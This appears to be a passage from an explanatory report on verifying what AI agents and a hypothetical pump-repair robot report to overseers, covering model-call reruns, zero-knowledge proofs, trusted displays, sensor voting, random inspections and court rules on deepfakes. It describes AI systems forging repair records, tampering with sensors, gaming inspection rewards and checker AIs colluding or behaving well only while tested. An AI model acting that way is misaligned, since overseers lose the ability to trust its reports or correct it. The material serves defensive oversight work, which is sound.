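Two other methods can check what a model server did without trusting its processor. The simpler one is to rerun some of the model calls and compare the new outputs with the recorded ones. The checker needs the same model, the exact prompts and the same settings.

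The operator must commit to the records before learning which calls the checker will choose, or it could correct only those records. Even then, a random sample can easily miss rare changes. Suppose an agent made 1,000 model calls, and the operator altered the replies in ten. Rerunning 50 calls has about a 40% chance of including an altered one, and a 95% chance requires rerunning roughly 260. If the operator altered only the reply that reported the slipped seal, a sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it. A better approach is to rerun every call that led to an irreversible action and sample the rest.

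Rerunning a model can also give a different output when no one has tampered with anything. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab took a language model set to always choose the most likely next word, sent it the same prompt 1,000 times, and got 80 different replies. Servers process requests in batches of varying size, which changes the order in which some numbers are added and therefore how the results are rounded. A tiny rounding difference can change which word the model chooses. The researchers removed the variation by modifying the software, but in a test on a smaller model, the modified software took 42 seconds to do work that had taken 26.

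A checker can avoid much of this by giving the model the recorded reply and calculating how likely each word was. A genuine reply should contain almost no unlikely words. This also takes less computing than generating a new reply, because the model can process all the words at once. Rerunning 5% of the calls therefore adds at most about 5% to the computing bill, plus the cost of a machine that the operator doesn't control. Access may be the greater obstacle, since companies seldom give outsiders the model.

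### Proofs that hide the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they ran a computation correctly without revealing its secret parts. The company first publishes a commitment to its model, a value that fixes the model's parameters without disclosing them. For each call, it then produces a proof that the committed model generated this reply from this prompt. Anyone can verify the proof from its content, so it is recheckable evidence, and a broken processor doesn't weaken it.

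The drawback is the time needed to make the proof. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took just under 15 minutes to prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model. The run itself takes about a second. The proof was under 200 kilobytes. Proof systems have probably become faster since, but an agent can make hundreds of calls to a much larger model in one task. At 15 minutes each, 400 calls would need 100 hours of proving. Jin and colleagues chose attestation partly because they consider such proofs too computationally demanding to be practical.

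| Method | What the overseer has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip and whoever controls the machine | 25–38% more time in the tests of Jin and colleagues; 0.44% for ledger entries in those of Shiina and colleagues, on a server that was already protected |
| Rerunning a sample | The checker's copy of the model, and luck or good judgement in choosing calls | At most roughly the share of calls rerun |
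| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the published commitment | Just under 15 minutes for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in 2024 |

Proofs are more practical for small computations. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) would allow either attestation or a zero-knowledge proof when an agent's permission to act depends on a calculation such as a dosage. At the pump, the computation might be a short program that checks whether ten minutes of pressure readings meet the standard. A proof would show whether the program applied the standard correctly to those readings, but not whether the readings were real.

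### Normal readings, a routine transfer and a familiar face

Even if the ledger is complete, the attestation is sound and every signature is valid, a person still has to look at the result on a screen. Three well-known cases show how much can go wrong there.

Stuxnet was a computer worm, discovered in 2010, that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. One version interfered with the valves that controlled gas pressure. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the security analyst Ralph Langner explains that this version first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop during the attack. Operators in the control room saw normal readings. The plant's automatic protection system received the same recording, so it did not trigger a shutdown.

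In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by falsifying what its employees saw on screen. Several employees had to approve any transfer from one of the company's main wallets, and they used a web page run by a wallet provider, Safe. The attackers had altered the page's code so that it showed a routine transfer, while the transaction sent for signing gave the attackers control of the wallet. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

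The signatures were genuine, so checking them could not have revealed the theft. Requiring several signers didn't help because they all relied on the same page, which is the same problem as having two cameras and one program. The altered code activated only for particular wallets, including Bybit's, so anyone else was unlikely to notice it in time.

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the financial officer and several colleagues, all of them synthetic. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million, or roughly $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

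The employee was right to be suspicious and sought more evidence before paying, but the fraudsters supplied that evidence too. An overseer who doubts a robot's report and asks the same robot for live video is in much the same position.

### A separate screen

The usual remedy for the Bybit problem is a trusted display, a small device with its own screen and very little software. It holds the signing key and shows what it is about to sign, so an attacker who controls the web page cannot change what the device shows. For the pump, the overseer's laptop might show the video and the log, while the device shows "Pump 4: close valve 4B, then open housing" and prompts for a button press.

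The device has to work out those words from the exact data it signs. If it takes a description from the laptop, it will display whatever the laptop's software supplies. Working out the words can be hard for complicated transactions. Bybit's signers had hardware devices, but such devices often show these transactions only as a string of characters that a person can't interpret. Approvals that name the action, its target and its details, as in Zhao's scheme for emails, are much easier to show on a small screen.

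When the material is too long to show on the device, the overseer can compare hashes instead. The laptop shows a 40-page repair plan with its hash, and the device shows the hash of whatever it will sign. Someone substituting another plan then needs one whose displayed hash matches.

People don't like comparing long codes, but short ones are easy to forge. Each character of a hash in the usual notation has 16 possible values, so an eight-character code has 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion. An attacker who keeps changing some harmless detail of a false plan would need about that many attempts to find a match. A modern graphics processor can do that in seconds. Twenty characters would require about 10²⁴ attempts, which is out of reach for practically anyone, but the overseer has to read all twenty. If the laptop has been compromised, it can also show the honest plan beside the hash of the false one,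 so the overseer needs a second, separately maintained computer to calculate the hash of the plan they read.

### Calling back

The standard precaution against a synthetic caller is to hang up and call the person on a number already known, not one given in the suspicious message. The Arup employee eventually exposed the fraud by calling head office, and the same call before the first transfer would probably have prevented it. At the pumping station, an overseer who receives an urgent request from "the duty engineer" to restart the pump could look up the control room's number in the company directory and call to check.

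A callback is a strong check because the forger would have to control a second channel that they didn't choose. It is also slow and interrupts somebody else. Companies can make callbacks less awkward by requiring them, so that a junior employee doesn't have to accuse a senior one of being a deepfake.

These precautions mostly demand attention. If an overseer approves 200 actions a day and a careful comparison takes 15 seconds, they would spend 50 minutes a day matching text that nearly always matches, and few people would keep that up. If the overseer soon makes a real comparison only one time in ten, a single false request has a 90% chance of getting through. But if only five of the 200 actions could flood a room or injure someone, giving each of those a comparison and a three-minute callback would take about 16 minutes a day, and we can reasonably expect an overseer to do that properly.

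Someone then has to decide which five, based on the commands that the device will sign. The robot's software shouldn't make that decision, and neither should a program that reads the description on the screen, since Bybit's signers saw a transfer that looked routine. Any command that the device cannot display in plain words should be classed as dangerous.

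## Independent sensors, inspections and witnesses

A callback works because the forger doesn't control the second phone line. An overseer can check the pump in the same way, by comparing sources that no single party could have falsified together, even if none of them is fully trustworthy. Control engineers have worked out how many false sensors such a comparison can tolerate when they know the system's physics.

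### Recovering the truth from partly false readings

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, studied industrial plants in which an attacker has taken over some of the sensors. One of the attacks that prompted their work took place in Queensland in 2000, when an intruder operated a council's sewage valves and flooded a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel. Their basic model has two equations:

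*x*ₜ₊₁ = *A* *x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C* *x*ₜ + *e*ₜ

Here *x* is the state of the plant, such as the level and inflow of a tank, and *y* is the list of sensor readings. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and *C* describes what each sensor measures. The attacker adds *e*, which can be any amount on the corrupted sensors and is zero on the rest. The overseer knows *A* and *C* but not which sensors are corrupt.

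The overseer can recover the state despite any *q* corrupted sensors exactly when every two different starting states would, over time, give different readings on more than 2*q* sensors. If two states gave different readings on only 2*q* sensors, the attacker could falsify *q* of those sensors in one case and the other *q* in the other, and the overseer would receive identical readings in both cases. When *q* = 0, this condition is called observability, meaning that uncorrupted readings determine the state.

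The corrupted sensors must therefore always be fewer than half of the total. A system with five or six sensors can tolerate at most two corrupted ones. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems reach this maximum, meaning that a system with randomly chosen numbers in its matrices would reach it. Real plants can easily be exceptions, because many of their sensors measure only one thing.

Suppose the pump fills a tank with three level gauges and two flow meters, and an attacker controls two of the gauges.

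| Instrument | Reading at 14:00 | Reading at 14:10 | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge 1 | 3.0 m | 3.1 m | No |
| Level gauge 2 | 3.0 m | 3.1 m | No |
| Level gauge 3 | 2.0 m | 2.1 m | Yes |
| Both flow meters | Inflow that raises the level by 0.1 m in ten minutes | The same | Yes |

The best general method is to choose the state that requires the fewest corrupted sensors. A level of 3 metres at 14:00 requires one false gauge and a level of 2 metres requires two, so the method wrongly picks 3 metres. The flow meters are uncorrupted but don't help, because they measure how fast the tank is filling, not how full it is. The method can therefore tolerate only one corrupted sensor among these five instruments, whereas with five level gauges it could tolerate two. Watching for longer would not raise this limit, which stops improving once the number of readings equals the number of quantities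 in the state, here two.

Changing the plant can help. If a trusted controller slows the inflow as the tank fills, the flow readings start to depend on the level, and the same five instruments can tolerate two false ones. Fawzi and colleagues prove that designers can usually choose a controller that allows the maximum number of false instruments to be tolerated, while still choosing almost freely how the plant behaves. The controller needs its own uncorrupted readings, for example over a wire that the attacker cannot reach.

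Finding the smallest set of false sensors can take impractically long in a large plant, though five sensors give only 32 sets to try. A more serious limit is that the method assumes the overseer knows the equations, the equations are linear, and the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) addresses measurement noise, which the basic model leaves out.

A tank of water comes close to meeting these assumptions, but a video of a robot fitting a seal does not, because no equation relates its pixels to a crack in the rubber. The overseer can still use the idea loosely by listing the other effects a sound seal should have: the pump should hold its pressure, the drain beneath it should stay dry, and the tank should fill at the expected rate. A robot that fakes one of these effects also has to make the others consistent with it.

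### Five sensors with one weakness

Counting sensors is useful only if they can fail separately. Suppose each of five sensors has a 10% chance of giving a good reading when the repair is unfinished. If they fail independently, the chance that all five do so is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that a fifth of each sensor's failures come from something they all share, such as a program that processes all the readings. This shared cause has a probability of 2%, and

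P(all five fail) ≈ 0.02 + 0.08⁵ ≈ 0.02

which is 2,000 times as high. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. Fifty more sensors behind the same program would leave the figure at 2%, while two sensors that were truly independent would bring it down to 1%.

Say a robot finishes 80% of its repairs, and five sensors give good readings for this one. The chance that the repair is unfinished would be about 1 in 400,000 if the sensors are independent, and about 1 in 200 if they share the 2% cause. The overseer would see the same five readings in both cases.

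An operator can estimate the 2% from past breakdowns if the causes are accidents. That rate is a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker will look for the shared cause on purpose. It is more useful to ask, for each pair of sensors, which password, program, power supply, network cable or technician could change both. If a pressure gauge and a camera both send their readings through the robot's computer, for example, an attacker needs to take over only that computer. The water company's own meter on the tank is probably a better purchase than a second camera.

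### Checking a random hundred

Sending a person to look is the most independent source of all, and also the most expensive. Fortunately the person doesn't have to visit every pump. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 recordings of repairs, of which 20 are forgeries, and an inspector picks 100 at random and compares each with the physical pump. Each forgery has a 90% chance of not being among the 100, so

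P(finding at least one) ≈ 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The exact answer, which accounts for the inspector never picking the same recording twice, is also about 88%. It depends heavily on the number of forgeries.

| Forgeries among 1,000 recordings | Chance that 100 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | Over 99% |

The calculation assumes that a visit always exposes a forgery. If the inspector recognises only half of them, because a later repair has covered the evidence, the 88% falls to about 64%. It also assumes that the robot cannot predict which pumps will be chosen. A robot that learns the list the night before can fix those pumps, and the chance of detection drops to zero. As with rerunning model calls, the overseer must have the recordings before anyone draws the sample. The 1,000 must also include every repair, since nobody can draw a recording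 that is missing from the list.

A clean result is weaker evidence than people tend to think. If 100 checks find no forgeries, the archive could still contain 28, since the checks would miss all 28 about 5% of the time. An overseer should therefore also inspect every repair whose failure could hurt someone.

Inspections can also remove the incentive to forge. Suppose training gives a robot a reward of 1 for an approved repair, nothing for honestly reporting a failure, and a penalty whenever an inspection exposes a forgery. If one repair in ten is inspected, the average reward for forging is 0.9 minus a tenth of the penalty, so honest reporting is better for the robot only if the penalty is above 9. A developer who set the penalty at 1, to match the reward, would still be training the robot to forge.

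### Equipment on the other side's territory

Arms-control inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades, because their sensors stand on land owned by the country they are inspecting. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on this problem for treaties that would limit nuclear tests, and described the results in *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (1988).

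Under the plan, the monitoring country would lower a sealed package of seismometers into a borehole in the host country. The package was fairly safe from physical attack because the instruments would detect anyone digging towards them, but the data was vulnerable because it had to travel through the host's territory. The package therefore had to authenticate its own readings before they left the borehole.

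The host country also worried that encrypted messages from the sensor package might carry more than seismic data. Simmons proposed authenticating the readings without encrypting them, so that the host could read every message but could not alter one unnoticed. The monitoring country, however, could still use its own key to forge readings of an explosion and accuse the host. To prevent this, Simmons proposed that several parties each contribute a signature, so that none of them could forge a reading alone and other countries could rely on the data. He also discovered that a signature can itself carry a few hidden bits, through what he called a subliminal channel.

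An AI company that lets an outsider install a recorder in its data centre would have almost the same worry as the host, because the recorder might leak trade secrets. Records that the company can read but not forge would address much of that worry. If the company also signed the records, it would be protected against an inspector who invents an incident.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses cameras in nuclear plants in a similar way. The cameras authenticate their pictures and sit in housings that show signs of any attempt to open them. Inspectors seal containers and later check the seals for damage. They also measure some of the material with their own instruments and compare the results with the operator's accounts. To divert material unnoticed, an operator would have to defeat the camera, the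 seal and the measurement, and make the accounts agree.

The agency chooses many of the containers it measures at random. A standard approximation for the number to check is

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*))

where *N* is the number of containers, *d* is the number that an operator would have to falsify to get a significant amount of material, and *β* is the acceptable chance of missing them all. For the pump archive, with *N* = 1,000, *d* = 20 and *β* = 0.05, the answer is 139 recordings. The useful part is *d*. The agency works backwards from the smallest diversion that would matter, where most auditors start from how many visits they can afford.

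None of this equipment can make a country cooperate. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras, and the agency later reported that it could not restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had produced. But the agency knew at once that it could no longer monitor the work. An overseer of AI systems could likewise treat a camera that stops working as a finding, rather than as a mere technical fault.

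### Recordings in court

Courts take nearly all their evidence from people with an interest in the result, yet the American test for admitting a recording is weak. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the recording needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is genuine. Testimony from someone familiar with the recording is usually enough. A chain of custody, a record of who held the recording and when, strengthens the case that it is genuine. The other side can then challenge the recording in front of the jury.

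Unsupported claims of forgery have had little success so far. In 2024, Just Security described a case at the European Court of Human Rights in which Russia disputed a photograph of one of its soldiers standing in front of tanks. Russia pointed to a faint halo around the soldier and to a second version of the photograph in which the number on a tank was missing. The soldier himself had replaced the picture on his profile with the version without the number. The court held that signs of "potential" fakery fell well short of showing that the photograph was fabricated.

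American rule-makers have drafted something similar. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) with two steps. A party who calls an item an AI fabrication must first offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it does, the side offering the item must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Eyewitness testimony would not ordinarily be enough at this second step, since a good fake could fool the eyewitness too. The draft note also deals with lawyers who try to make juries doubt everything. It cites a case in which the court excluded a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in dispute.

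Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, proposed eight examples of what would count as evidence of fabrication, which Brinsa (2026) goes through in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. They include inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the chain of custody and independent evidence that contradicts the item. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording.

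The draft suits lawsuits better than pump repairs. Opponents in a lawsuit can demand files and question witnesses, but an overseer who has only the robot's files may never find evidence of fabrication, even with good reason to suspect it. The "more likely than not" standard is also far below the 95% certainty that restarting the pump might require. An overseer can instead put the burden of proof on the robot from the start.

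A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers openly AI-generated output, such as a program's finding that two faces match. The latest version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body decided in June 2026 not to act on the rule for now and sent it back for further study, together with the deepfake question. The committee discussed deepfakes again in Boston on 15 October, where OpenAI's Shira Anderson said she did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Neither rule is in force, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee, by contrast, has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence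 and deepfakes and expected to have the text ready in November, according to Wilbur (2026) in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

The American committee is waiting mainly because few judges have encountered the problem. Of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey in January 2026, 15 said that a party had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. That count would have missed any fake that nobody suspected. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings convincing enough to get a person indicted. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and the fabrication was revealed in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI.

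### Can every sensor be corrupted?

Majority votes, inspections and court procedures all depend on some evidence that the suspect cannot tamper with. A capable enough AI system might be able to tamper with all of it. In the Alignment Research Center's post on distinguishing mechanisms, Christiano sets out the case for relying on hardened sensors anyway, then explains why this approach makes him nervous.

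The aim is to make tampering harder than doing the task. If fooling the gauge, the meter and the camera takes more effort than fitting a seal, a system that searches for plans with good readings will tend to find the honest plan first. Developers would install many redundant sensors and pay people to look for ways to defeat them. Christiano points out that a human rebellion today could hardly succeed without leaving a trace. The defenders can also use AI, so the contest is between the systems that might tamper and every other system. Many of the frightening plans involve building a second agent to do the tampering, and overseers can watch specifically for that.

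How secure a sensor needs to be depends on how hard the task is. Fitting a seal is easy, but if a pump's housing is cracked beyond repair, tampering with even a hardened gauge might be easier than getting the pump to work. Sensors that are good enough for routine work may therefore fail on the jobs where an overseer most needs them.

Christiano also warns that developers who keep improving their sensors may get systems that work well for a long time and then fail suddenly and catastrophically. The tank example shows how this can happen on a small scale. With five level gauges, the overseer gets the right answer when the attacker controls one or two, and a confident wrong answer when the attacker controls three. The estimate doesn't get gradually worse before it fails. The only warning is that one gauge, then two, disagree with the rest, and an overseer who discards those readings and carries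 on will miss it.

A less demanding goal is to make sensors that nobody could fool by accident. A plan that fools them would then have to come from a process aimed at fooling them, and developers might detect that aim even if they could not recognise tampering in the predicted results. Christiano considers detecting the aim the main obstacle, because the part of a system that proposes plans might also find successful ones without distinguishing tampering from honest work.

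Sensors can't guarantee reliable evidence, I think, because a system could corrupt everything, but this is a weak argument against installing them now. A maintenance robot that controls its own camera and log does not thereby control the water company's meter, what a technician sees or complaints from people whose taps run dry. Christiano himself accepts that these difficulties may stay manageable for a long time, perhaps even with fairly superhuman systems. The objection is strongest for a system that works across many organisations, because it would have access to the sources the overseer was relying on to be independent.

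### When a second AI is a second witness

Technicians are expensive, so an overseer will be tempted to have another AI system do the checking. Whether this adds independent evidence depends mostly on what the second system can observe. If it only watches the same video as the overseer, a perfect forgery will fool it, however clever it is. But it could use a different robot to open the housing and inspect the seal with a separate camera, which would give it evidence that the first robot did not supply.

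Two AI systems that examine different evidence can still make the same mistakes, which makes the second a weaker check on the first. They may come from the same developer, share training data or find the same cases hard, as with the image models that often missed the same fakes. An operator can measure the overlap by planting known faults. Suppose two AI checkers each inspect the same 200 pumps with faulty seals, and each wrongly passes 20. If their mistakes were independent, about two pumps would get past both checkers. If 12 do, adding the second checker reduces the share of faulty pumps missed from 10% to 6%, rather than to about 1%.

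Planted faults can measure a checker's honest mistakes, but they are a poorer guide to whether it would cover for another system, because a checker that recognised the test could behave well until the test ended. The overseer can reduce the risk of collusion by ensuring that the checker gains nothing from an approval, cannot exchange messages with the robot, and makes its own observations before reading the robot's report. The last precaution also guards against instructions hidden in the report. Two copies of the same model might still favour each other without communicating if training gave both a habit of passing doubtful work, so using a model from another developer is safer.

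The committee's note on Rule 707 lists sensible questions for anyone who wants to rely on such a checker. Judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether someone else can reproduce the result. For the pump, reproducing the result is the easiest of these requirements to meet. After the second robot has submitted its findings, a technician can choose a few of the housings it passed and open them.
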